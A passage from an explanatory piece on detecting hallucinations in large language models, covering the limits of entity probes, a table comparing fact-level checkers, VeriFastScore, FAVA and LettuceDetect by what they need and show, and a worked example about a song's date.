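A probe that looks for false entities can easily miss false relationships between real ones. For example, "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity" is false, but everything it names is real. Probing also requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A probe on an open model can check another model's text, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, but the open model then has to process the whole text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results with a more complex probe, but that probe also looks for false entities rather than false claims.

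### What the user sees

| Method | What it needs | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-level checker with a reference | A source or search results | Claims with verdicts, and the evidence if the checker keeps it |
| VeriFastScore | Search results | Claims with verdicts, but no reasons |
| FAVA | Retrieved documents | Errors marked in the text, with their type and often a correction |
| LettuceDetect | A supplied source | Unsupported words, but no reasons |
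| Entity probe | A model's hidden states | Suspicious names, dates and citations, as the model writes them |

For the song sentence, LettuceDetect or an entity probe would ideally highlight "1983". The reader would know where to look but not what was wrong. A fact-level checker could show that the single's release in March 1982 contradicts the claim about the first performance. To highlight the error, it would still have to match the claim to words in the sentence.
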